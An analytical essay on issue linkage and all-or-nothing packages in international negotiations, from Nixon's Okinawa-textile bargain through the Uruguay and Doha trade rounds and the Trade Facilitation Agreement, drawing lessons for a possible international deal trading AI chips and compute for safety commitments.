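A government may link issues only when it expects linkage to work, and some scholars argue that states add a second issue only when they were likely to agree on the first anyway. But a government may also offer an extra benefit because the talks are failing.

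Researchers seldom know why a government linked issues or kept them separate, but Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, was able to use White House recordings and transcripts of Henry Kissinger's telephone calls to study Richard Nixon's disputes over textile imports. Southern textile producers had helped Nixon win the 1968 election, and he wanted Japan, Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea to limit their exports. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, had publicly promised to recover Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since the Second World War. Around May 1969, Nixon decided to make the island's return depend on Japanese concessions over textiles.

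At a summit that November, Sato secretly agreed to restrain Japan's textile exports, but he couldn't deliver. The exporters were a major part of his coalition, and the dispute continued for almost two years. Nixon kept the two issues linked, put a surtax on imports, and then gave Japan a deadline of October 15, 1971. Japan signed that day, and the US Senate approved the return of Okinawa in November.

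Taiwan also depended on the United States for its defence, which gave Nixon leverage over it. In April 1971 his treasury secretary, John Connally, suggested threatening Taiwan and the other textile exporters with a withdrawal of American troops. Nixon and Kissinger refused because they were secretly negotiating with Beijing, and any wavering over Taiwan could have upset those talks. Textile agreements with Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea had to wait until the United States had settled with Japan. Canada's car exports were a comparable economic problem, but Nixon had nothing to link to trade there, because the United States could hardly stop defending its neighbour.

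In a dataset, Japan would probably count as a linked success, and the other countries as unlinked cases with slower results. Linkage would therefore look effective partly because Nixon avoided it where it would have hurt him most. Musgrave concludes that a president's power to keep issues separate may matter more than the power to link them.

### Farm trade

Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, reports the largest estimate in favour of linkage. She studied US negotiations over farm trade with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999, and found that tying farm goods to industrial goods made both Japan and the EU more likely to open their farm markets. An earlier working paper, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001), gives the details.

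Davis compiled 270 cases, 156 with Japan and 114 with the EU. Each case was one commodity in one negotiation. She graded the result as no, minor or major liberalisation, and graded linkage from 0 to 3. Talks on farm goods alone scored 0, and loosely connected talks scored 1. The Tokyo Round of the 1970s scored 2 because its agenda was broad but countries could pick which of its ten agreements to sign. The Uruguay Round scored 3 because countries had to accept its agreements as a single package. Legal complaints that covered farm and industrial goods together also scored 3. She then ran an ordered probit, a regression for ranked outcomes, controlling for US threats, economic growth, government budgets and domestic politics.

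Moving from no linkage to the strongest kind raised the chance of major liberalisation in Japan by about 70 percentage points, give or take 11, with everything else held at its average. A ruling that Japan had broken trade rules raised it by 66 points, and the strongest US threats raised it by 38. Linkage also helped with the EU, where adverse rulings had no significant effect.

Davis attributes the result to who lobbied. When the head of the world trade body put all the Uruguay Round texts into one draft in December 1991, Japan's export association endorsed the whole draft and urged its government to be more flexible on farming. Japan gave up its ban on rice imports in 1993. But in the 1998 Asia-Pacific trade talks, countries could opt out sector by sector. Japanese business stayed largely silent, and the government refused even a small concession on fish. A chip company that expected new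 export markets from a bundled AI agreement might likewise lobby for safety rules it would otherwise ignore.

The 70-point estimate is much less reliable than it looks. About 21 of the Japanese cases come from the Uruguay Round, and the regression treats them as separate observations, although Japan decided only once whether to accept the round. Anything else that made the early 1990s a good time for farm reform could be mistaken for an effect of linkage. The linked and unlinked cases also often involved different demands. On beef, for example, the United States repeatedly asked the EU in unlinked talks to lift its ban on hormone-treated meat, and the EU refused. In the Uruguay Round, the United States instead obtained a cut in EU export subsidies. Japan ended its beef quota during a legal dispute in 1988, before the Uruguay Round package existed.

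The two big trade rounds in Davis's data, which predate the Doha Round, both ended in agreement. She therefore measured how much farm liberalisation a completed package contained, and her data are of little use for estimating how often packages collapse.

### Clauses meant to win support at home

Since the North American Free Trade Agreement of the 1990s, US negotiators have put environmental clauses into trade deals, partly to win over environmentalists. Attaching safety conditions to chip exports is a fairly close parallel, because in both cases the conditions are meant to satisfy sceptics in the country opening its market.

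In *Organizing for Issue Linkage*, Lee collected the positions of 32 US environmental groups on environmental clauses in trade agreements from 2002 to 2023. Groups with extensive ties to intergovernmental environmental bodies tended to support the linkage, while the others tended to oppose it. Those ties helped a group find out whether the partner country was complying and press for enforcement if it wasn't. The Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth declined to endorse the US trade deal with Peru, even though the Bush administration had promised to write seven environmental treaties into future trade agreements. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which worked closely with international bodies against illegal logging, was more supportive of trade deals.

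Lee controlled for the groups' revenue, campaign donations and access to politicians, but groups that like working with governments may still be more inclined both to join international bodies and to accept trade deals. Lee measured what the groups said about the deals, which is weak evidence on whether the clauses slowed or blocked any of them. Partner countries were often eager to comply with the clauses, so the resistance Lee describes came largely from people the clauses were supposed to please. A US government that sold chips in return for safety promises could face the same resistance from AI safety groups that had no way to check whether the buyer kept them.

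### Alliances

Most treaty datasets contain only signed treaties, so they can't show whether linkage helped anyone reach agreement. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, dealt with this by searching diplomatic histories for alliance talks that failed. The full data cover 308 negotiations that involved a European power between 1815 and 1945. Of these, 181 produced an alliance and 127 did not.

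Trade and defence are easy to negotiate separately, so a trade offer in alliance talks is a fairly clear case of linkage. Poast used matching, pairing each negotiation that included such an offer with a similar one that did not and comparing the results. According to his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, an economic offer in talks held from 1860 to 1945 raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points.

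Historians may have left some offers out of their accounts of failed talks, which would make linkage look more effective than it was. When Poast allowed for this, the effect was at most 23 points. Only 20 of the 308 negotiations included an economic offer, and only 12 of those offers concerned trade, so a handful of talks could change the estimate a great deal.

Before 1860, by contrast, a trade offer lowered the chance of agreement by 51 points, although this estimate rests on even fewer cases. Poast had expected trade offers to help less before 1860, because free-trade agreements became an accepted tool of European diplomacy only after Britain and France signed one that year. Until then, governments often suspected that free trade mainly served Britain. In 1816, for example, Britain offered to help Spain suppress rebellions in its colonies if Spain opened those colonies to trade, and Spain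 refused. That offer was closer to a demand than a gift, but Poast's data count both demands and gifts as offers of linkage. The results from the two periods fit the idea that an added issue helps only if the other side wants it.

Matching can only remove differences that the researcher has measured. In a later book, described in a roundtable from the international security forum ISSF, Poast argues that the outcome of alliance talks depends mainly on whether the parties' war plans are compatible and whether they have attractive alternatives. He did not match on either factor for the earlier period. If governments that already agreed on whom to fight were also more likely to offer each other trade, some of the apparent benefit of linkage came from that agreement.

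Poast's dissertation also looked at whether linked alliances held, focusing on buffer states, which lie between two rivals and are especially likely to be invaded. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than other buffer states, and their allies broke the terms less often. *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation* concludes that linkage should be useful in nearly any context. That conclusion is too strong. A government may have offered trade to a buffer state because it already wanted to keep that state independent.

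### Climate talks under consensus

The negotiations Poast studied involved between two and five states, and Davis looked at the United States and one partner at a time, even when the two were part of much larger talks. In UN climate talks, nearly 200 governments have to reach consensus on emission cuts, money, technology and forests. Those talks are the closest of these settings to a global AI package.

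In *To Link or Not to Link?*, the political scientist Heather McKibben studied when governments try to change the agenda of such talks by watching recordings of the 2007 Bali and 2009 Copenhagen conferences. According to the *Web Appendix for "To Link or Not to Link?"*, states tried to add an issue in about 21 percent of her observations and to drop one in about 11 percent. Sierra Leone, for example, wanted to add the enforcement of forest law, and Brazil wanted to postpone carbon capture.

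McKibben scored each agenda by how differently governments valued its issues, as a rough measure of how much room there was for a deal. When there was more room, the states that would suffer most without an agreement were less likely to add issues, presumably because they didn't want to risk losing a deal that was within reach. The biggest emitters, which would bear the highest costs under an agreement, were more likely to try to drop issues. Her measures are coarse, since she assigned each state's position largely by its bloc, and she did not test whether adding issues led to agreement. But her results make the selection problem worse, because they suggest that the number of issues depends partly on the prospects for a deal. They also suggest that a frontier state opposed to limits on its own AI development might try to keep benefit sharing off the agenda because including it would make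 an agreement easier to reach.

Jepsen (2011), in *Fra konflikt til kompromis* ("From conflict to compromise"), tried to estimate what linkage achieved in the same talks. He treated rich and developing countries as two self-interested blocs, judged how likely they were to agree on each issue by itself, and compared this with what they agreed in Cancún in 2010. They agreed on more than he expected on technology, forests, adaptation to climate change and finance. Rich countries confirmed a promise of $100 billion a year from 2020, and the agreement made developing countries' efforts depend on money and technology. Linkage did little for emission cuts, because the United States and China both strongly wanted to avoid deep ones and neither could offer a concession that mattered more to the other.

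The deadlock over emission cuts also held up other issues. Before Copenhagen, some developing countries refused to settle forests and finance unless rich countries accepted cuts, and a fairly complete text on forests never became a formal decision there. A year later in Cancún, the Mexican hosts deliberately avoided binding cuts, and the forest agreement passed. Jepsen compares the real talks with separate talks that never took place, so his baseline is his own judgement. The explicit exchange of money for action in the Cancún text is firmer evidence that linkage helped.

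The dissertation *Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed* (Jepsen 2013) examined 25 linkages across three rounds of climate talks. Negotiators put together package deals only when linking issues offered potential gains, leadership was effective and governments considered the process legitimate. Even then, the bargaining was inefficient.

The Fridtjof Nansen Institute's *How France Delivered COP21* emphasizes legitimacy more. It attributes the failure in Copenhagen to the Danish hosts, who had about 28 countries write the final text and left out the rest. France ran the 2015 talks on the principle that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, and they produced the Paris Agreement. An all-or-nothing rule therefore doesn't always prevent a deal among nearly 200 states. However, the Paris Agreement let each country choose its own emissions target, which made the dispute that had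 deadlocked the Copenhagen talks much less contentious.

Limits on frontier AI, like emission cuts, would depend heavily on restraint by the United States and China. A global AI package could end up like Cancún, giving recipient states money and technology in return for some commitments but securing little restraint from those two countries. The evidence from smaller negotiations is more encouraging, but it mostly concerns allies and trading partners. It applies best to a deal in which the United States offers chips to one country that can't easily get them elsewhere, as Japan could get Okinawa only from Washington. It is a poor guide to a bargain between the United States and China, which are rivals and may each hope to do without what the other offers.

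## Did the all-or-nothing rule cause the Doha deadlock?

Governments have twice tried to conclude a global trade round as a single undertaking. The Uruguay Round (1986–94) ended with all 123 participants accepting one set of agreements and creating the World Trade Organization (WTO). The Doha Round began in 2001, and the WTO's members set it aside in 2015 with most of it unfinished. Both rounds ran under almost the same rule, so the rule alone can't explain why only one succeeded.

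### How the Uruguay package passed

Until 1995, the main rules of world trade came from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty, and the largest traders did most of the bargaining. Only 44 of GATT's 84 members exchanged concessions in the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, according to Wilkinson's *Back to the future* (2017).

*Single Undertaking* (Patel 2003) traces the all-or-nothing rule to the European Community. Other governments suspected that the Community wanted to protect its farm policy, since the rule would let it reject the whole deal if demands on farming went too far. Latin American farm exporters also supported the rule, because if nothing could pass without agriculture, the United States and the Community couldn't largely exclude it again, as they had in the Tokyo Round. In Brussels in 1990, these exporters rejected compromises that rich countries had reached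 among themselves, because there had been too little progress on farming. Holding out worked, and the round produced a farm agreement after three more years.

The package grew during the Uruguay Round. The 1986 declaration that launched the round put the single undertaking in its part on goods. Developing countries had insisted on separate talks about services, so that nobody could demand a concession on one in return for a concession on the other. But in December 1991 GATT's director-general, Arthur Dunkel, issued a draft covering both, and said that no part of it was agreed until the whole was. Changing the draft required consensus, and Patel says that only changes the major industrial countries had agreed among themselves got through.

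Under the final bargain, developing countries accepted rules on services, intellectual property and investment, and rich countries promised to open their markets to farm goods, textiles and clothing. *Trade, Intellectual Property Rights, and the World Trade Organization* explains that most rich countries already had strong intellectual property protection, so the new rules on it mainly forced developing countries to change their laws.

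Refusing the package would have left a country much worse off. The largest traders announced that they would leave GATT as soon as the WTO existed, so a country that stayed out would have had neither the old rules nor the new ones to protect it. Suppose a government thought the package was 2 points worse than GATT, but that losing all protection against its biggest customers was 10 points worse. It would sign, even though it would have preferred no new agreement. Wilkinson also describes how the new organization's promise of stronger dispute settlement and closer review of members' trade policies made some developing countries less worried about the unequal terms on market access.

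Many developing countries soon decided they had made a bad deal. Nogués (2004) argues in *Unequal Exchange* that developing countries gave concessions worth more than those they received. Their tariff cuts were proportionally deeper, and some had to spend more than their whole development budget to comply with new rules on customs valuation, food safety, technical standards and intellectual property. But several developing countries were already cutting their tariffs for their own reasons, and Nogués thinks these cuts often helped them grow.

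The market access promised to developing countries was disappointing. Matthews (2013) writes in *Doha Negotiations on Agriculture and Future of the WTO Multilateral Trade System* that rich countries used the flexibility in the agreement to offer little new access for farm goods. Those that had subsidised farm exports heavily could continue to do so, while countries that had never subsidised them were forbidden to start. Rich countries also put off most of their textile liberalisation for as long as the agreement allowed, and China then joined the WTO and captured most of the gains in manufactured goods. Finger and Nogués point out in *The unbalanced Uruguay Round outcome* that the costs to developing countries, such as higher prices for patented goods, followed from legal obligations, while nothing guaranteed the benefits in the same way.

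### What waited for what

This resentment helped prevent members from launching a new round in Seattle in 1999. Two years later in Doha, rich countries won over the doubters, led by India, by calling the talks a development round. In the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration* (2001), ministers promised to put developing countries' needs at the heart of the work and to ask them for "less than full reciprocity", meaning smaller cuts in industrial tariffs than rich countries would make. They set a deadline of January 1, 2005, and agreed to conduct, conclude and bring into force nearly all of the negotiations as a single undertaking. The undertaking covered about 20 subjects, according to the WTO's *The Doha Round texts and related documents* (2014).

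Members attached conditions to one another's priorities from the start. Developing countries wanted the new round to address their difficulties in carrying out the Uruguay agreements. The European Union wanted talks on services and industrial goods to keep pace with those on farming, so that it could weigh its gains against its concessions to farm exporters. Rich countries also wanted rules on investment, competition policy, government procurement and customs procedures. Trade negotiators call these the Singapore issues, after the 1996 conference where ministers took them up. Under the Doha declaration, talks on them would start after the next ministerial conference, if members agreed by "explicit consensus" on how to conduct them.

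That conference, in Cancún in 2003, collapsed. Rich countries were in effect asking for four new sets of rules in return for farm reforms that many developing countries thought they had already made concessions for in the Uruguay Round. In July 2004, members dropped investment, competition and procurement, kept customs procedures, and agreed on a framework for the rest. This is the best evidence from Doha that adding issues can block an agreement. Wolfe (2008) mostly defends the single undertaking in *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO*, but says the framework was possible only because members put those three issues aside. That wasn't the only change, though, since the United States and the EU had also said in early 2004 that they were ready to negotiate an end to farm export subsidies.

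In Hong Kong in 2005, ministers tied the remaining subjects together more tightly. They wanted equally ambitious market opening in farm and industrial goods, so neither could be settled without the other, and they informally agreed to delay services until they had settled the formulas for both. The EU agreed to end its export subsidies by 2013, but only as part of a full farm agreement. Because that agreement was tied to the other subjects, the EU's concession could not take effect until all of them were settled.

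Nobody had defined what would count as equal ambition. Wolfe quotes the chair of the industrial talks, who reported that members had no common method for measuring the balance and insisted on judging it for themselves. Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general, suspended the round for several months in 2006 because members were so far apart. In 2007, Brazil's foreign minister complained that the "exchange rate" between farm offers and demands on industrial goods was too high.

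In July 2008, ministers met in Geneva to settle farm and industrial goods only, and came closer to agreement than ever. Lamy said that year that members had settled 80 percent of the matters under negotiation. But they couldn't agree on a special safeguard mechanism, which would have let developing countries raise farm tariffs temporarily when imports surged or prices fell, and the meeting collapsed. Under the single undertaking, everything they had settled had to wait until they resolved the safeguard dispute.

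When negotiators first published the entire draft package in April 2011, the main obstacle was industrial tariffs. The farm text had barely changed since December 2008. In July 2011, members even dropped a small package meant for the poorest countries. In 2013 they agreed separately on a few parts of the agenda, notably customs procedures, but they were no closer to agreeing on the main bargain.

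At the Nairobi conference in December 2015, members set the round aside. The US trade representative, Michael Froman, had written beforehand that the world should free itself of "the strictures of Doha". Many developing countries disagreed, and the South Centre's *The Doha Mandate and the Value of the Doha Work Programme* (2015) argued for keeping the original mandate. Smaller groups could now negotiate on single subjects, but members would have to revisit the Doha agenda before starting another global round. Wilkinson thinks developing countries lost most from this. Under the single undertaking, they could refuse new rules that rich countries wanted until they got farm reform, but rich countries that negotiate among themselves don't need to offer that reform.

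### The case against the rule, and for it

Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, trade experts at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, blame the single undertaking, which they called Doha's "fatal flaw". The WTO, which had 151 members in 2008, decides by consensus, so an agreement passes only if no member present objects. Wolfe concedes that small members can use the single undertaking to get as much as possible in return for not vetoing a deal.

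That is the holdout problem from the earlier three-state example, but it doesn't describe the later collapses very well. The disputes of 2008 and 2011 were mainly between leading members, and a worthwhile deal on farm or industrial tariffs would have needed their consent under any rule. If members had voted instead, the United States, the EU or India might have lost. Wolfe asks whether a package would have had any chance of ratification after a major trader lost a vote and walked out.

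Wolfe also defends the single undertaking because it makes trades between subjects easier, and cites Davis's work on the exporters who lobbied for the whole Uruguay package. He adds that WTO members tried separate talks on agriculture and services in 2000, and that these "went nowhere". But those talks are a poor test of what separate talks can achieve, because the Doha declaration absorbed them less than two years later and many governments were already hoping for a larger round in which they could get more for their concessions.

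The package was also less rigid than the phrase "all or nothing" suggests. Members left out labour rights to launch the round and dropped three of the Singapore issues to revive it. The poorest countries would have made no tariff cuts. Small groups did most of the detailed bargaining, and the other members only had to accept the result at the end. Wolfe therefore sees the single undertaking as a way to combine many smaller deals. Writing in the spring of 2008, just before the Geneva collapse, he expected the rule to make possible whatever the round achieved. He later blamed the collapse on ministers having too little time to prepare for difficult decisions.

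His defence is weaker on the subjects that could have passed on their own. Members made progress on export subsidies and customs procedures years before agreements on either took effect, and for most of that time the single undertaking was the official reason to wait. But the Doha declaration expressly allowed members to put early agreements into force, provisionally or permanently, and to count them in the final balance of the negotiations, an option they seldom wanted to use.

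Their reason was that a government that gives its partners what they most want at the start has less to offer them later. The Uruguay declaration contained a similar exception, and the European Community reportedly said it was interested in an "early harvest" only at the end of the round. Removing the single undertaking from the Doha declaration might therefore have changed less than its critics expect, because governments that were saving their concessions for the final bargain would still have wanted to save them.

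### Was there a deal to be had?

A package can also fail because no version of it is acceptable to everyone who must approve it. Evenett (2013) makes this argument in *The Doha Round Impasse*, using a two-stage model. Two negotiators, one for the industrialised "North" and one for the developing "South", first agree on tariff cuts. Each then needs enough support at home to ratify them. The more the North cuts its own tariffs, the more the South must cut in return, so that support from the North's exporters outweighs opposition from its firms that lose protection. The South faces the same problem. Trade negotiators use the term "landing zone" for the range of deals that both sides could ratify.

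A hypothetical example shows how the landing zone can shrink. Suppose the North cuts its tariffs by 10 points and can ratify the deal only if the South cuts its own by at least 4. The South can ratify a cut of up to 8, so any Southern cut from 4 to 8 would work. Evenett then adds the promise of less than full reciprocity. Lamy described this as the North making two-thirds of the effort and the South one-third, which Evenett reads as a Southern cut of no more than half the North's. That limits the South's cut to 5, so the range narrows to between 4 and 5.

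| For a 10-point cut by the North | Least the North needs | Most the South could ratify | Most the promise allows | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise of smaller Southern cuts | 4 | 8 | No limit | 4 to 8 |
| With the promise | 4 | 8 | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| The North wants more in return | 6 | 8 | 5 | None |
| The South's legal tariff limits are 5 points above its actual tariffs | 9 | 13 | 5 | None |
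| Other developing countries fear Chinese imports | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 to 5 |

In the third row, the South could ratify a cut of 6, 7 or 8, and the North would accept any of these, but a promise made to help the South still prevents a deal. The promise was probably one of the concessions rich countries made to launch the round, and dropping it later might have led developing countries to walk out.

Evenett thinks the North did want more in return over time. Several supporters of trade lost their seats in the 2006 US congressional elections, and in 2007 the president lost the special authority that made it easier to get trade deals through Congress. The boom before the financial crisis also reduced the pressure to reach an agreement, because exporters that could barely fill their existing orders had little reason to lobby for one. EU exports grew by an average of 12 percent a year from 2001 to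 2007, whereas they had fallen by an average of 2 percent a year during the Uruguay Round. The United States was the only large economy whose export growth had not sped up, which may help explain why it pushed so persistently for deep cuts.

The fourth row shows the effect of unilateral reform. WTO members negotiate over bound tariffs, the legal maximum each may charge, and many developing countries had already cut their actual tariffs far below that maximum on their own. If a country's bound tariff is 20 percent and it charges 10, halving the bound tariff leaves the actual tariff unchanged. In the example, the South's bound tariffs are 5 points above its actual tariffs, so the North must ask for a cut of 9 in bound tariffs to get an actual cut of 4. The South would give up almost nothing in the first 5 points, but all 9 count against the promise that it would cut by no more than 5.

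Something similar happened in farming, with the sides reversed. In 2007 the United States offered to cap its farm subsidies at $17 billion, down from an earlier offer of $22 billion, but American farmers were then receiving only roughly $11 billion. India's trade minister, Kamal Nath, said the offer had "no logic or equity". US manufacturers were just as unimpressed by cuts in other countries' bound tariffs. Economists generally think such limits have some value because they stop governments from reversing reforms later, but neither side would concede much in return for them. Both had already made reforms on their own that they could otherwise have traded for concessions.

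The rise of China is another popular explanation. A tariff cut in a WTO round normally applies to imports from every member, so a country such as Brazil or India that opened its market to the United States would also open it to China. Evenett doubts that this alone caused the deadlock. In the last row of the table, fear of Chinese competition lowers the maximum the South could ratify from 8 to 6, but the promise already limits the South to 5, so nothing changes. His argument depends on the promise holding, and the United States was trying to get around it by asking large emerging economies to eliminate tariffs in whole industries. If the United States had succeeded, their fear of Chinese imports would have mattered a great deal. China's growth also gave rich countries a reason to ask for more, and the model allows for that.

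Wilkinson puts more weight on the development promises, which he thinks were too small. He argues that Doha offered to fix a few of the problems left by the Uruguay Round in return for extending trade rules into more areas where rich countries would gain most. The draft farm text was more generous than his account suggests. It would have required rich countries to cut their bound farm tariffs by an average of at least 54 percent, and most developing countries by an average of no more than 36 percent, with many exceptions on both sides. Wilkinson and Evenett can both be partly right. The promise of smaller cuts for developing countries was enough to put off exporters in rich countries, while developing countries, remembering the Uruguay Round, still doubted that the benefits would arrive.

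### How much linkage explains

Evenett's model has only two parties and a single measure of trade reform. It can produce a deadlock without 151 vetoes or any linkage between subjects, so neither was necessary for Doha to fail. But the model leaves out deals that exchange concessions across subjects, so it can't show whether one would have rescued the round. Evenett notes that adding something the North's exporters want would reduce the tariff cuts they need.

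By that reasoning, the Doha package may have offered too little to the countries that would have to reform their farm policies. Hufbauer and Schott thought slow progress on services had weakened rich countries' interest in the round. Wolfe suggests that Doha also suffered because the telecommunications, finance and information technology industries had already obtained separate agreements in the 1990s and no longer needed to lobby for a larger one. Dropping most of the Singapore issues got the talks moving again in 2004, but it also removed things rich countries wanted.

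The all-or-nothing rule seems to explain the collapse at Cancún fairly well and much of the delay to smaller agreements, but only a modest part of the failure on farm and industrial tariffs. If members had negotiated each issue separately from the start, they would probably have agreed on customs procedures, and perhaps export subsidies, years earlier. Deep cuts in farm tariffs would still have been unlikely, because the countries protecting their farmers would have received little in return.

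The Uruguay Round suggests that Doha also lacked a threat against countries that refused the deal. A country that rejected the Uruguay package stood to lose its existing trading rights, which made the package very hard to refuse. Doha's negotiators kept the all-or-nothing rule, but a country that rejected their package would keep everything it had under the WTO. An AI agreement would resemble Doha if every party could reject it and go on buying chips or training models as before. A coalition of chip producers could recreate the Uruguay threat by cutting off chip supplies to countries that stayed out, but it would risk the resentment that followed the Uruguay Round. The threat would also have little force against a frontier state with its own chips.

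The parallel with Doha would also require broad membership and a consensus rule. A UN negotiation that tied frontier safety commitments to compute for recipient states would have both, and disputes over data centres or cloud credits could hold up rules on testing dangerous models. A bargain between the United States and China would not have as many vetoes as Doha, but it could still stall over substantive disagreement. If the two governments can't agree on a limit for frontier training, no procedure will produce one, and tying compute for other countries to that limit would only make those countries wait.

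Finally, for the Doha comparison to hold, AI negotiators would have to be offering each other things they already had. A recipient state that promised not to train frontier models it couldn't afford would be like a country cutting a tariff it didn't charge. So would a frontier state that promised access to chips already on open sale, unless the buyer feared future export controls and would make concessions for a guaranteed supply. The two sides would have more to trade than the Doha negotiators did if the frontier state offered a large quantity of chips that the recipient couldn't get any other way, in return for inspections the recipient would otherwise refuse.

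## What happened when trade negotiators split the package?

In December 2011, with the Doha Round stuck, WTO ministers agreed to look for subjects they could finish before the rest. They started with customs procedures and adopted the Trade Facilitation Agreement (TFA) in Bali in December 2013. It took effect in February 2017, after two-thirds of the members had ratified it. Chatham House, a London think tank, calls it a milestone because it was the first multilateral agreement since the WTO's creation. Members have since concluded one more multilateral agreement, on fishing subsidies. Smaller groups have negotiated on technology tariffs, services, investment and e-commerce, with mixed results.

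### Duties that wait for help

The TFA's measures include processing documents before goods arrive and setting up "single windows", where a trader can submit all the documents for a shipment in one place. Some measures cost very little, but others need computer systems and trained staff that poor countries lack. Many developing countries had already accepted customs rules in the Uruguay Round that they couldn't afford to carry out, and they didn't want to do so again.

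The TFA therefore lets each developing country sort the measures into three categories. The least-developed countries, the poorest group of members, get extra time under the legal text, which is reproduced in the TFA Database's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement*.

| Category | When the duty begins |
|---|---|
| A | When the agreement takes effect, or up to a year later for a least-developed country |
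| B | On a later date that the country sets |
| C | On a later date that the country sets, after it has received help to build the necessary capacity |

Suppose a developing country needs foreign help to build a single window, so it puts that measure in Category C. When the agreement takes effect, the country tells the WTO's customs committee what help it needs and roughly when it expects to be ready. Within a year, the country and its donors report what they have arranged. Within another 18 months, they report on progress, and the country sets a firm date. If no donor has come forward, the country can ask for more time to set that date. But if it says nothing by the deadline, it must carry out the measure within a year after that.

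A country that later finds it can't meet its date automatically gets a first extension of up to 18 months, or three years for a least-developed country. Anything longer needs the committee's approval. If the committee refuses and the country insists it still lacks the capacity, five independent experts examine the claim. Other members can't bring a legal case over the measure during the examination.

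Donors promise much less. They "agree to facilitate" help on terms they negotiate with each recipient, and no donor owes a set amount. The recipient is protected because its duty doesn't begin until it has the capacity to meet it. Conditional access works in roughly the reverse way, since a state that breaks its commitments loses its chips. Waiting for capacity suits customs reform partly because a country with slow borders bears much of the cost itself, whereas a country that put off a rule on dangerous AI could endanger everyone else.

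### India's hold-up

The TFA was one of ten decisions in the Bali package. India cared most about another one, on public food stocks. Its government buys grain from poor farmers at set prices and supplies it cheaply to poor households. Under WTO rules, these purchases are farm support, which most developing countries must keep below 10 percent of the value of a crop's production. The support is measured against a fixed price from 1986–88, not the current market price. If the fixed price of a crop is $100 a tonne and the government pays $250, the support counts as $150 a tonne, even if the market price is $240 and farmers gain only $10.

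In Bali, members agreed not to bring legal cases over existing food-stock programmes while they negotiated a permanent solution, which they hoped to reach by 2017. Negotiators call this kind of promise a peace clause. Members also set a deadline of July 31, 2014, for adopting the protocol that would add the TFA to the WTO's rules.

Six days before that deadline, India told the other members that the protocol would have to wait for a permanent solution on food stocks. *India's Stand at the WTO* (2014), a Lok Sabha Secretariat briefing for India's parliament, explains why. Rich countries had concentrated on the TFA since Bali and neglected the other decisions. Developing countries feared that once rich countries had the TFA, they would not return to negotiate on food and developing countries would have lost their "bargaining space". India had already accepted the customs rules in Bali, so it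 was a holdout in the strict sense.

Members missed the deadline, and the dispute lasted until November 27, 2014, when they adopted three decisions together. *Decisions adopted on TFA, food security and post-Bali work* (Raja, 2014) sets out the terms. Members adopted the TFA protocol and agreed to resume work on the rest of the Doha agenda. They also extended the peace clause until they could agree on a permanent solution, however long that took, and promised to try to find one by the end of 2015.

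India's trade minister told parliament that the outcome addressed the country's concerns, The Hindu reported. The outcome made India's food programme legally safer, but India had asked for a permanent solution and got a new target date instead. Members missed that date and still haven't agreed on a solution.

The hold-up delayed the TFA by about four months and also affected subjects unrelated to food or customs. Roberto Azevêdo, then the WTO's director-general, told reporters that the "political link" between the two decisions had paralysed negotiations in all areas. Ministers had taken customs procedures out of the Doha package, but each member could still block the protocol, so India could tie customs to food again without a single undertaking.

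The least-developed countries were more worried about who would pay for the reforms. Uganda, speaking for the group, told the same meeting that a new fund, the TFA Facility, had given them some of the clarity they wanted.

### Implementation and aid

The record on implementation is good. The WTO's *Members finish review of Trade Facilitation Agreement, agree steps to boost implementation* (2026) reports that 162 of the 166 members have ratified the agreement. The overall implementation rate rose from 71.6 percent at the end of 2021 to 89.6 percent in December 2026, and from 34.2 to 72.3 percent among the least-developed countries. These rates are based on governments' own notifications, so they don't prove that every new procedure works well at the border.

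The evidence on aid is less encouraging. By early 2026, members had made 364 requests for extra time, three-quarters of them for Category C measures, according to Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement*. The December review found that countries still had trouble getting help, and that single windows and border agency cooperation remained difficult. Thirteen countries had carried out 41 Category C measures with their own money. Some may have tired of waiting for donors, and others may have needed less help than they first thought.

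About a third of all Category C measures fall due between 2026 and 2030, according to Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement*. The WTO's *Trade Facilitation Committee advances TFA review and discusses implementation support* (2026) reports that in October 2026 several groups of developing countries expressed concern about the future of the TFA Facility because donor funding was uncertain. If donors cut back, much of the remaining work could be late, and the countries responsible for it would not be breaching the agreement.

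The economic benefits have so far fallen short of the WTO's forecast, though not of every forecast. *Trade and Welfare Effects of the WTO Trade Facilitation Agreement* (Beverelli, Gourevich and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the TFA had raised trade by 1.17 percent and GDP by 0.12 percent. In 2015, the WTO had forecast increases of 2.06 to 2.73 percent in trade and 0.34 to 0.54 percent in GDP. Later forecasts for trade were lower, at 0.6 percent from the OECD in 2018 and 0.2 percent from Kumar and Shepard in 2019. The 2023 study used data from the first three years of implementation, when many poorer countries had barely started, and Beverelli and colleagues expected the effects to grow.

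### Agreements among some members

The other way to split a package is to negotiate with fewer countries. The Information Technology Agreement was an early success. In 1996, 29 governments agreed to abolish tariffs on computers, chips and telecommunications equipment. The agreement took effect the next year, once participants accounted for about 90 percent of world trade in those goods. More than 80 WTO members now take part. In 2015, more than 50 of them extended it to another 201 products. India had joined the original agreement but stayed out of the expansion.

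Participants in the agreement also abolish these tariffs for WTO members that haven't joined. This follows the WTO's most-favoured-nation principle, under which a benefit for one member normally goes to all, but it lets outsiders free-ride. Suppose the participants import $100 billion of a product each year and abolish a 5 percent tariff on it. If outsiders supply 10 percent of those imports, their exporters save $0.5 billion a year in duties, and their governments give nothing in return. If outsiders supply half, they save $2.5 billion, and the participants may decide to keep the tariff as a bargaining chip. Negotiators therefore wait until participants account for a critical mass of world trade in the product, which Chatham House puts at about 90 percent.

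That threshold gives very large traders something close to a veto. From 2014 to 2016, 46 WTO members negotiated an Environmental Goods Agreement to abolish tariffs on products such as solar panels. China objected to free-riding and to full liberalisation of some sensitive goods, and the talks failed. The others would have struggled to reach a critical mass without China.

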